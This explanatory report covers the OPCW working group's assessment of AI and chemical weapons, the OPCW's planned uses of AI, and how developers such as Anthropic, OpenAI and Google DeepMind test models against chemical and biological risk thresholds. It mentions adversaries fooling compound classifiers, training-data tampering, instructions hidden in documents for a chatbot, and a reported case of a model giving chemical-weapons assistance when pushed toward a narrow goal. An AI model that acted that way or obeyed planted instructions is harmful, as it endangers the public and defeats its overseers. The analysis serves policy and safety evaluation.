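The group was also concerned about attempts to hide a chemical. Inspectors and emergency services identify many substances from their spectra, which are patterns that show how a substance responds to light or breaks apart in an instrument. Software traditionally compares the pattern with a library of known ones. AI can also suggest what a substance is when the library has no match.

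In the OPCW report, the group warned that a sophisticated adversary who understood an AI model used to classify compounds could design a hazardous compound that the model would classify as harmless. At their Shanghai meeting, members had also discussed people tampering with such a model's training data. Unlike the others, this danger grows as inspectors rely more on AI. A laboratory that confirms the model's answer by another method would be harder to mislead. The group gave no example of anyone designing such a compound, and the paper it cited for this risk was about validating AI methods for safety testing.

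### What the group thought remained hard

The group's members and speakers described many limits at their meetings and did not always agree. In April the subgroup on synthesis called planning a synthesis "largely a solved problem", well supported by reliable software. It did not consider remote laboratories a reliable way to make chemicals without people on site.

At the same meeting Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one, a Polish company that sells synthesis-planning software, was much less confident about planning. He estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail, and argued that inaccurate planning software was a bigger obstacle to automation than the robots. His company would benefit if customers agreed, but failure rates this high would make a sequence of several reactions unreliable. If each of five steps had that chance of failing, independently of the others, a machine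 that could not correct its mistakes would complete the sequence only 3 to 17 times in 100. A tested procedure should do better, since the estimate covers reactions in general.

Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and a member of the group, thought truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away. He said the published data were too poor and too hard to reproduce, and warned against hype about running thousands of reactions automatically. Software can be good at finding a plausible route on paper and still be poor at predicting whether each step will work in the laboratory.

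In June the subgroup on synthesis gave a more cautious account of planning software. It reviewed publicly available tools and found that they typically lead users to routes already published in scientific journals, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Finding new routes, especially to complex molecules, required more sophisticated software, and judging whether those routes would work required "deep human expertise". A public tool may therefore shorten the literature search for someone seeking a well-known compound without revealing much that was not already published.

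Programs that design new poisons by proposing variants of known agents usually generate very large and vague sets of structures, and the subgroup said it was extremely difficult to decide which of them mattered. Retrosynthesis software does not help until someone has picked a target. Someone also has to make and test a compound to find out whether it has the predicted properties. The subgroup called this testing a bottleneck and suggested that it could also be a place to monitor for misuse.

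The final report's discussion of misuse leaves out these points about published routes, failed reactions and the need for testing. It does note that automated laboratories are found mostly in advanced research settings, and that cost, intellectual property and safety concerns make their future hard to predict. The report says that AI tools can lower barriers, but omits the finding by the group's own specialists that the public tools mostly return what chemists have already published.

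### What the evidence can support

The group relied mainly on review articles, which are a reasonable way to find out what automated laboratories can do. They are less useful for judging misuse, because these reviews were mostly about legitimate research, where trained chemists have proper equipment and can ask colleagues for help. They do not show what someone without those advantages could achieve.

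The OPCW report cites no source for its description of what AI agents can do, or for its statement that a lack of tacit knowledge has constrained weapon-makers, though that idea is familiar. Its claim that AI could let less skilled people do complex chemistry relies heavily on a 2025 article by Cindy Groff-Vindman and colleagues about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Biology may be a useful comparison, but the practical obstacles are different, because organisms reproduce themselves while making more of a chemical takes more starting material.

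The report's most direct experiment on misuse, the 2022 drug-discovery study, took place entirely on a computer. The studies of toxicity prediction measured how accurate the models are, and the group reported no study that measured uplift.

It also reported no test of its own on whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Members saw a live demonstration of AI for drug design at the June meeting and considered trying AI tools that might help with their reading. Günter Povoden, who led the subgroup on simulation and training, had raised the idea of red-teaming emerging technologies in 2024, but the report contains no such exercise.

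The report also doesn't cite any system cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards) or any results from developers' dangerous-capability evaluations. It mentions Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as examples of work on AI safety, but gives none of their findings. It cites a US Department of Homeland Security report on reducing AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only when discussing how AI could help with detection and response.

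The group had given frontier models some attention. In April Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind told members how her team looks for threats, tests models against limits they should not cross, and adds safeguards. According to the OPCW summary of that meeting, several members worried that language models could help people make or obtain chemical weapons. Members asked whether existing evaluations were good enough to identify changing threats. They also wanted developers to watch for warning signs across many conversations, and wanted countries to coordinate on safety tests.

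Little of this discussion reached the final report. Its executive summary warns that people could use language models to undermine the Convention, but the report's detailed discussion of misuse is about synthesis software, property prediction and automated laboratories. It therefore does not examine how much a general-purpose chatbot could help someone who does not know how to use specialist software.

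The group also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to combine members' contributions into draft text for the report, and members reviewed the results. AI also helped with the glossary, which defines a large language model as a program that imitates human experts using "knowledge bases and inference rules". That describes an expert system, an older kind of program that follows rules written by people. The human review did not catch the mistake. It does not affect the findings, because the group used the term correctly elsewhere, but it could mislead diplomats, the readers most likely to need a glossary.

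### What the group recommended

Recommendation 1 is that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through staff assessments, expert meetings, small groups within the Scientific Advisory Board or a combination of these. In April and June, the subgroup on prediction and sensors had discussed a more ambitious option, a permanent AI unit under the Board. Under the final version, the OPCW can choose a much cheaper arrangement.

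In Recommendation 2, the group wanted the OPCW to formally follow the development of automated laboratories, work with the universities and companies that build them, and gain enough expertise to judge the risks itself. It also proposed "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases". These could provide the practical tests that the working group did not carry out, depending on how the Secretariat designed them.

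Under Recommendation 4, the Secretariat would keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI software for planning syntheses, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without verification. Staff would contact the companies, explain the risks and encourage them to take precautions. The group stressed that listing a company would not mean endorsing it. It did not specify who could see the list, and a public list could also help people who want to avoid checks find tools without them.

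The OPCW report describes three precautions that companies could take. They could verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their employers and purposes before giving them access to advanced functions. They could block attempts to design prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals. They could also run "red-flag" evaluations, which test a model for dangerous capabilities, before releasing it. The group took red-flag evaluations from a 2025 paper by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues about biological AI models, and acknowledged that it was adapting an approach from another field.

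Each precaution would work better for some products than for others. A company can check the users of an online service, but has much less control over a downloaded program. A filter can detect a chemical on the Schedules fairly easily, but would have to predict toxicity to detect a dangerous chemical that is on no list, and would sometimes be wrong. Of the three, only testing before release could work equally well for open-source software, since the developer can still decide not to publish.

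None of the three is a formal recommendation. Recommendation 4 asks the OPCW only to "promote active governance approaches", which fits the group's view that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. In April, Teodoro Laino of IBM had suggested that chemists adopt a system like the one in cybersecurity, where researchers who find a weakness report it to those who can fix it before publishing the details. That proposal did not become a recommendation either.

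Recommendation 5 asks the OPCW to form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, scientific publishers and journals. The group cited the OPCW's earlier work with chemists on ethical guidelines and a 2025 US National Academies workshop where journal editors and others discussed the risks of publishing AI research in biology. It hoped that AI developers would learn more about the Convention and its work. Such contacts could reduce careless publication and help developers who had never thought about chemical weapons, but they would do less to stop someone who already intended to make one, unless developers also changed their products.

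### Would the warning signs work?

In Recommendation 6, the group answered the Director-General's question about red flags by asking the OPCW to draw up a list of indicators that would help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI, perhaps through workshops with experts from States Parties. The group suggested four indicators to start with and thought the list should change as the technology did. The table shows who would probably hold the evidence for each indicator and who else might trigger it.

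| Suggested indicator | Who would probably hold the evidence | Legitimate users who might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or making scheduled or toxic chemicals without a legitimate context | Suppliers, customs services and the laboratory | Researchers working on antidotes, pesticides or detection |
| Unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms | The company running the platform | Toxicologists, or chemists starting a new project |
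| Anonymised access to software for sensitive queries | The company running the platform, perhaps without knowing who the user is | Firms protecting an unpublished invention |
| Rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates | The platform or laboratory doing the work | Drug companies and self-driving laboratories |

The first indicator has little to do with AI, since authorities can already look for people acquiring toxic chemicals without a good reason, whether or not they used software to plan what to do with them. The other three depend mostly on records that neither the OPCW nor national authorities normally keep. The company that runs an online platform has its query logs, and a firm that has installed the software on its own computers has the logs for that software. If someone has downloaded an open-source tool, there may be no log outside that person's computer.

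The OPCW report explains why signs of misuse may increasingly appear in digital records, but not how authorities would learn of them. Companies could report suspicious activity voluntarily, or governments could require them to. Either way, someone would have to decide what to report, how to protect customers' secrets, and which country should receive the report when the user, the company and the laboratory are in different countries.

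The indicators would also produce false alarms. Chemists look up scheduled and toxic substances to develop antidotes, test detectors and make workplaces safer. Under Recommendation 14, the Secretariat itself would explore using AI to look for new ways of making chemical warfare agents, so that it could prepare for them. Its queries would look suspicious on a platform that could not identify the user.

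Such indicators could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform has 100,000 users, ten of whom intend harm. An indicator that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flagged would intend harm. For that share to reach about half, the indicator would have to wrongly flag only one in every 10,000 legitimate users. The group gave no error rates for its indicators. As sources for them, it cited the article on synthetic biology, a general database of AI risks and draft American guidance on managing the misuse of AI models.

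The indicators use phrases such as "without legitimate context" to separate suspicious behaviour from normal research. This is difficult because a log can show what someone asked a program but not why, and inspectors face the same problem under the general purpose criterion. Identity checks would help, since a company that knows a user's employer and project can rule out many false alarms without involving the authorities.

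Rapid prototyping may become less useful as a warning sign. The group expected automated laboratories and AI agents to test new compounds faster and in greater numbers, so behaviour that looks unusual today could become routine in drug research. The group also wanted the indicators to cover accidental misuse, such as mistakes by people who lack expertise. The same pattern of queries could come from someone who might need training or advice, or from someone planning an attack, which would call for a criminal investigation.

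## How does the OPCW want to use AI itself?

The working group also wanted the OPCW to use AI in its own work. Eight of its 16 recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, concern the Secretariat's tools, staff and preparedness. They cover software that reads declarations, models that help identify unknown chemicals, a chatbot, and a search for poisons that nobody has made yet. The group generally wanted software to assist experts, who would still make the decisions. Hotchkiss, the Scientific Advisory Board's secretary, and Mousannif, the working group's vice-chairwoman, listed "Human control must remain central" among the main conclusions in their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

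Other arms control bodies had started using AI earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. By October 2024 it was using machine learning to review surveillance video from nuclear sites and alert staff to events such as the unexpected removal of a cask of radioactive material, according to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024). The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna was using machine learning to analyse data from 306 monitoring stations. Both organisations collect large amounts of digital data, while the OPCW would have to start with paper records.

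### Following a declaration through the system

According to the OPCW report, about 90 States Parties submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages. Declarations arrive in any of six official languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff enter the non-standard ones by hand, which takes time and introduces mistakes. The Secretariat also lacks the structured records it would need to search for inconsistencies across countries and years.

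Recommendation 7 proposes a system similar to one the IAEA has begun to develop. If a government sent a scanned declaration in Spanish, with a handwritten figure for its exports of a Schedule 2 chemical, the software would first turn the image into text and keep the original. It could misread a digit or a decimal mark. In Spain, "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes, so a program that assumed the English convention would record a figure a thousand times too large.

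The software must not correct mistakes in a government's declaration, however obvious. The IAEA calls this the "as-declared" principle, and the working group adopted it. If a program removed a contradiction, the Secretariat could lose evidence of an error or of an attempt to hide something, and the government could object that the record was no longer its own.

Next, the software translates the text into English, and someone professionally fluent in both languages checks the result. Chemical names are particularly hard to translate because the same compound may have different names in different languages and naming systems. The software then copies details such as the chemical, quantity, year and trading partner into database fields. It might attach a quantity to the chemical in the next row, or record an export as an import, so an expert compares the entries with the original, corrects them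 and approves the record.

The approved record goes into a secure database that staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for "organophosphorus chemical weapons" could also find documents that mention only nerve agents. The database keeps a history of who checked, approved and opened each record, so the Secretariat can tell whether a mistake came from the software or from a reviewer.

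Staff could then look for inconsistencies. If one country declares that it exported ten tonnes of a chemical and its customer declares that it imported four, the Secretariat can ask why. There may be an innocent reason, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The software could also create false discrepancies. Each transfer has two quantities, one from each country, so if the software misread 1 per cent of quantities and nobody noticed, about 2 per cent of the pairs that should match would not. Among 5,000 transfers, that would be about 100 false discrepancies.

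The main reason for human approval is that an unresolved discrepancy can become a doubt about whether a state is complying with the Convention, and the Secretariat would have to explain how it reached that point. The group wanted qualified staff to make every decision about what a declaration says and what it means for verification.

Approval only helps if the reviewer checks the work, and someone who has seen hundreds of correct pages may start to approve the next one without reading it closely. The group recognised this risk of over-reliance and wanted staff training to encourage "a healthy scepticism" towards automated results.

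Expert review of the group's own report missed the glossary's mistaken definition of a language model, although the group called such review essential at every stage. Besides drafting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, members used an image generator called Nano Banana to make illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled. In an annex, the group said this collaboration produced better work than either people or AI could have produced alone, but it made no comparison to support that claim.

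The group proposed starting with a small set of declarations under close supervision and expanding the system as confidence grew. Staff would test the software on documents with known contents and set an error rate above which they would review the results systematically. The group did not suggest a rate or estimate the cost, so the savings are uncertain. If experts have to compare every field with the original, the system would save typing but relatively little checking, at least at first.

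Under Recommendation 8, the Secretariat would review its other verification work for places where AI could help. The group suggested using AI to search public sources, draft risk assessments for inspections, and judge from satellite images whether a team could reach a site. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Britain told the Executive Council in October 2026 that members should update verification "in light of technological developments", but the British statement did not mention AI.

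### Identifying an unknown chemical

Matching a sample's spectrum with a library works well for common industrial chemicals, but a new substance has no entry in the library.

AI can add entries by predicting a spectrum from a chemical structure. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses, so the software has to predict where a molecule will break. Many of these programs represent a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds and learn from measured spectra how similar molecules behave. The group wrote in the OPCW report that these programs work orders of magnitude faster than conventional quantum-mechanical calculations. The OPCW could compute spectra for large numbers of suspected agents, their precursors and their breakdown products without anyone making them. If the spectrum of a field sample matched a prediction, analysts would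 have a candidate for what the sample contained.

Software can also start from the spectrum and propose a structure. This is more useful when analysts have no idea what the chemical is, but the answer may be ambiguous because molecules with the same atoms in slightly different arrangements can have very similar spectra. Analysts can combine the methods by using one program to propose structures and another to predict the spectrum of each, then comparing the predictions with the sample's spectrum.

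The group wrote that programs can now infer structures with high accuracy, but gave no accuracy figures for chemical warfare agents. Much of its evidence on nerve agents came from one of its members, Keunhong Jeong, then at the Korea Military Academy. He is the first author of four studies the report cites, including one that predicted spectra for new types of nerve agent. The research is directly relevant, but other laboratories would need to repeat it before the OPCW relied on it. The group also wanted independent checks on claims about how well these models perform.

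Combining sensors can make a result more reliable, especially if they measure different properties, because a harmless substance that misleads one is then unlikely to mislead the other. If two detectors each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent, both would raise one together in only 0.25 per cent of cases. But if each detects 90 per cent of real releases, both would detect the same release only 81 per cent of the time. Requiring both to agree would therefore reduce false alarms but miss more real releases.

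Fusion software, which combines the readings, can handle this trade-off more flexibly. It can start with an estimate of how likely an attack is and revise that estimate after each reading, giving less weight to sensors with high error rates. An EU project called EU-SENSE used this method with fixed and mobile sensors. Other software can learn to give a sensor less weight when the air is too dry for it to work well.

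One commercial analyser uses the result from one instrument to narrow the second instrument's search. If infrared light shows that a compound contains chlorine, the second instrument's software searches only chlorinated compounds. This reduces the chance of a wrong match, but if the first result is wrong, the search excludes the correct compound.

Under Recommendation 9, the Secretariat would evaluate existing models for these tasks and develop its own where necessary. It would also test whether AI can interpret readings from sensors on drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which could warn inspectors of a hazard before they approached it. Several of the group's examples of sensor fusion came from other fields, such as diagnosing lung cancer and detecting fires, so the results may not apply to battlefield samples contaminated with soil and smoke.

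### Why the results must stand up to challenge

If a laboratory result becomes part of an accusation that a government used chemical weapons, that government will probably question the method, the instruments and the people who used them. An analyst can defend a match to a pure reference sample by showing the measurements and inviting another laboratory to repeat them. A match to a computed spectrum is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the sample resembles what a program predicted.

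The group therefore wanted any method that uses AI to meet the same strict performance criteria as the rest of the OPCW's verification work. It suggested that the Designated Laboratories, which the OPCW has approved to analyse samples, help check models against reference standards. A newly invented agent may have no reference sample, so a laboratory might have to make a very small amount to confirm the identification. The Convention allows this for protective purposes.

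An unconfirmed AI identification is best treated as a lead. Analysts can use it to decide which substances to test for first. In an emergency, it may be enough to justify an evacuation or a better mask, because people could die if responders wait for proof. Accusing a state requires much stronger evidence.

### The AI Research Challenge

The OPCW had already begun paying for research in these areas. In July 2024 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Research Challenge, which offered four teams up to €65,000 each for a year's work, or €260,000 in total. It invited proposals on subjects such as chemical forensics, medical treatments and the use of public information to check reports of chemical attacks, but not on its own business processes (OPCW, 2024). Members of the Scientific Advisory Board and Secretariat staff judged the entries.

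The European Union and Britain funded the Challenge, according to *Enhance OPCW’s ability to detect and respond to current and future chemical* (2025). The winners were the University of Alberta in Canada, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, the Korea Military Academy, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The OPCW had strongly encouraged entries from all member states, but all four winners came from wealthy countries.

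*Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025) describes the Alberta team's plan to develop chemical language models, which learn patterns in written descriptions of molecules much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in sentences. The models would predict new toxic compounds, and the team would build a reference library to help the OPCW recognise known and unknown agents.

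The Korean team planned to collect data on the toxicity and vapour pressure of organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents and many pesticides. Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates. It helps inspectors judge whether the main danger is breathing the substance in or touching it, and which detectors and protective clothing to take. *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025) lists mission planning as one use of the models that would draw on this data.

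The British laboratory was using published mass spectrometry data to develop tools that find distinctive chemical signatures. According to *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools capable of identifying unique chemical* (2025), the tools would help the OPCW compare samples of chemical warfare agents. Investigators compare samples to find out whether they could have come from the same source.

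The teams had until the end of 2025 to deliver their final reports, after which the Secretariat would decide which ideas to take further. The working group's report, published in March 2026, did not include any of the results, though the group expected the Challenge to provide "a wealth of information". The projects show what the OPCW hoped AI could do, but the group had not yet used them as evidence that it works.

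### Staff, a chatbot and virtual training

Most of these proposals depend on Recommendation 10, under which the Secretariat would try to hire data scientists and software engineers. The group also wanted five to ten existing OPCW specialists to receive advanced training in overseeing AI, because chemists and inspectors are more likely than programmers to notice an answer that makes no scientific sense. Hiring would compete with inspections for money during the budget shortfall.

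Recommendation 13 is for a chatbot that could translate and summarise documents, draft reports, and give inspectors technical information about equipment or chemical processes. The IAEA already has one, which runs on the agency's own computers with no internet connection. The group wanted the OPCW's version isolated in the same way to protect confidential information, but did not explain how inspectors would use it while working abroad.

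Isolating the chatbot would not remove every risk, because someone could hide instructions to it in a document that staff then load. The group wanted the Secretariat to check inputs and restrict access, and it wanted people to check the chatbot's answers before using them.

Recommendations 11 and 12 concern training. Inspectors could use headsets to practise in a simulated chemical plant or at the scene of an attack, while an instructor changed the scenario. Researchers in Vienna, working with the non-profit Fondazione SAFE, have developed simulated witnesses who react to the trainee's tone and may give wrong answers if questioned aggressively. This could help inspectors practise interviewing, which is difficult with a fixed script.

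Simulations reproduce heat, heavy equipment and fear less well. They can cause nausea, and trainees who do well in them may become overconfident. At their September meeting, members tried a respirator with a built-in headset, which at least makes trainees work in a real mask. The group concluded that inspectors should keep training with real chemical warfare agents under controlled conditions.

### Searching for agents that do not exist yet

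Recommendation 14 is the most sensitive of the eight. It calls for the Secretariat to explore AI tools that could "map the chemical space" around known chemical warfare agents, meaning the large number of related molecules that chemists could in principle make. The tools would predict how toxic, volatile, stable and easy to detect these molecules would be. They would also search for new ways to make known agents, particularly from chemicals that are not on the Schedules.

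There is a good case for predicting the spectra and properties of possible new agents in advance. The group wrote in the OPCW report that thousands of compounds related to known agents might be as lethal but fall outside current controls. A Novichok nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess in England in 2018, and States Parties added this type of agent to Schedule 1 only the following year. With predictions already made, the Secretariat might recognise a new agent the first time someone used it and already know which masks and detectors would work.

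The search could also find what the group called "blind spots" in verification, where someone could make an agent without a scheduled precursor. The general purpose criterion already bans any such weapon, but knowing about these gaps would help States Parties decide whether to change the Schedules and help inspectors recognise unusual combinations of chemicals and equipment.

However, the results would also be valuable to a weapon-maker. They could include a shortlist of likely poisons, ways to make them that avoid existing controls, and predictions of which ones detectors would miss. The group's synthesis specialists had thought it extremely difficult to pick out the computer-generated structures that matter. If the Secretariat's experts managed it, anyone who stole their work would benefit too.

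Supporters of the idea could reply that a weapon-maker can already run similar software. This is a reasonable argument about raw predictions, some of which anyone can generate with public tools, but a much weaker one about a list that experienced chemists have checked and narrowed down. Because the predictions could be wrong, checking them might also require laboratories to make and test some of the compounds.

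The working group did not weigh this danger when it made the recommendation, even though the recommendation directly follows a paragraph warning that malicious people could use property prediction to search for new poisons. Recommendations 7, 11 and 13 specify secure storage, offline operation or an isolated system, but Recommendation 14 contains no security requirement. The group said elsewhere that the OPCW should run its AI systems in isolation and control access to them, and that it must protect their outputs. Those precautions would make theft harder, but they do not settle whether the Secretariat should produce the most dangerous information at all, or whom it should share it with.

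Sharing predicted spectra is the hardest part, because the group wanted States Parties to be ready for new agents too. A library of these spectra helps only the laboratories that have it, but sharing it with 193 governments would give it to some that others accuse of using chemical weapons. Adding a chemical to the Schedules would also reveal to the public that it was dangerous.

The Secretariat could keep possible production methods to a few staff, or avoid generating them, and share only the spectra that laboratories need for detection. But someone could use software that infers structures from spectra to help work out which compounds the OPCW was worried about. Warning governments about broad families of chemicals would reveal less, but would also be less useful for identifying a particular sample.

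Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical, and left political considerations to the Director-General and States Parties. Deciding what to keep secret requires both technical and political judgement. That decision also arises before anyone acts on Recommendation 14, because the Alberta project set out to predict new toxic compounds and put them in a reference library.

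## How do AI developers and government institutes test for chemical weapons risk?

The OPCW's advisers started from the software that chemists use, whereas AI developers test how much further someone who wants a weapon would get with their model. If the help reaches a level the developer has defined as dangerous, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Developers usually group chemical and biological weapons together, and most of the tests they publish in that category concern biology.

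### How the method works

OpenAI had outside specialists, including a chemist, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023. Later that year Anthropic adopted a policy requiring stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passes a certain level of capability, a principle that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as "if-then".

A developer first decides which potential attackers it is worried about, because a science graduate with no weapons training and a well-funded team of experts need different kinds of help. It then describes how much help to those attackers would be too much, and this becomes the capability threshold.

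Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make the public version refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, refusals could hide what the model can do, and someone who later bypassed them would discover those capabilities before the developer did.

If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule this out, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controls who gets exemptions, pays people who report weaknesses, and guards against theft of the model, since a thief could run it without the classifiers.

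Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### Where the developers set their thresholds

Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, so helping someone poison one person would not be enough by itself.

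The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, and the main obstacle to developing them is a shortage of experts. A model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for those experts. Anthropic assesses whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do all the work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic changed this definition in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, so the new definition looks harder to meet, though Anthropic called the change a clarification.

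The timing matters because the next major model was harder to classify. In June, Anthropic judged in the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and its sister version Mythos 5 that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still restricted access to advanced biology on these models more tightly than on weaker ones, so its safeguards did not depend only on the definition.

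OpenAI sets similar thresholds. A model reaches its High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if it added little to what other chatbots already offered.

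Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it looks for scenarios in which a model gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. It builds these scenarios from published literature, past cases, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data, and the company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated announcement).

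### What Anthropic tested in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a full round of tests in detail. The two names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly.

Anthropic concluded that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It stated the CB-1 finding more firmly in the summary than in the detailed section, where it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold and that it was treating the model "conservatively". The finding is therefore a precaution backed by some evidence, and Anthropic has not shown that a graduate with the model could make a weapon.

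| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by chemistry experts | Chemical weapons | Two experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's; one gave it 0 |
| Ratings by biology experts | Biological weapons | Median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| 16-hour team exercise | Protecting a crop from an engineered fungus | Teams without specialists nearly matched teams with them |
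| Long virology tasks | Acquiring a virus | 0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80 for notable capability |
| Questions with images | Virology | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| DNA design | Viruses, and screening by DNA suppliers | Met all the criteria for 1 of 10 viruses |
| RNA design | Biological sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants |
| Prediction of virus shells | Harmless viruses for gene therapy | Beat a specialised program |

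Only the first row is about chemistry. All the automated tests are biological, and Anthropic titled that section of the card "Biological risk results". CB-2 also covers chemical weapons, but Anthropic's reasons for finding that the model had not crossed it end with the difficulty of developing "novel biological weapons".

Anthropic put an organic chemistry benchmark in a separate part of the card, among tests of the model's usefulness to scientists. Mythos 5.1 led on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including this one. Skill in organic chemistry could help someone make a chemical weapon, but an ordinary chemistry benchmark does not measure whether the model can help them overcome the specific obstacles to making one.

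The safeguards also emphasize biology. Anthropic described the extra restrictions on Fable 5.1 as covering areas "such as biology and cybersecurity". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, mentions safeguards for the same two areas. This emphasis makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the added protections fit the chemical half of the threshold. Fable may still refuse questions about nerve agents, because developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests.

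Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1, also treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2 and reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in the combined biological and chemical category. It also explained its decision in terms of biology, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

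### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, so developers can use them to compare models. A high score shows that a model has knowledge a weapon-maker might need, but not whether a beginner would know which question to ask or could act on the answer in the lab. Question sets also become less useful as models improve. The best Claude models all scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions, so the test is no longer much help in judging which of them is more dangerous.

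Expert probing, or red teaming, comes closer to real misuse because a specialist can ask follow-up questions, notice mistakes and press for detail. Anthropic's experts worked with the model on scenarios for catastrophic attacks and then scored its help. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 3 meant help like that of a knowledgeable specialist. A score of 4, which no expert has yet given a Claude model, meant insights that few experts could provide.

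The three chemists' scores covered almost the full range of the scale. One chemist may have asked weaker questions, worked on a harder scenario or had higher standards. With only three people it is impossible to tell, and one more reviewer at either end could change the overall result. The scores are also opinions about uplift, because nobody compared what a chemist achieved with the model to what a similar chemist achieved without it.

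The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors in scaling up, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. The model also understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. This is somewhat reassuring about beginners, the group CB-1 covers, but a competent chemist could get more out of the same model.

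Unlike question sets, agent tasks can show whether a model recovers from mistakes and keeps track of a long plan. Anthropic's agent tasks involved viruses and biological sequences. A chemical equivalent might ask the model to plan the synthesis of a harmless compound and revise the plan when simulated results go wrong. The model's performance would depend on how realistic the simulated failures were.

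Refusal tests measure how readily a model helps when asked, rather than how much it knows. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had given assistance towards chemical weapons in tests that pushed it to pursue a narrow goal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A model that is willing to help may not know anything that matters, and if a model with extensive knowledge refuses, safety depends on how hard the refusal is to get round.

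### Uplift trials, and the gap in chemistry

In an uplift trial, two groups attempt the same harmless or hypothetical task, but only one can use the model. If the organisers assign enough people at random, differences in the results should come from the model rather than the participants.

Anthropic ran such trials in 2025 for Claude Opus 4, asking participants to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Its *System card* (2025) reports the results, along with those of virology tests and expert probing. The company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it under stricter safeguards.

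Planning is easier than laboratory work, sometimes much easier. In mid-2025 Active Site, an American research group, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models tested were older than those of 2026.

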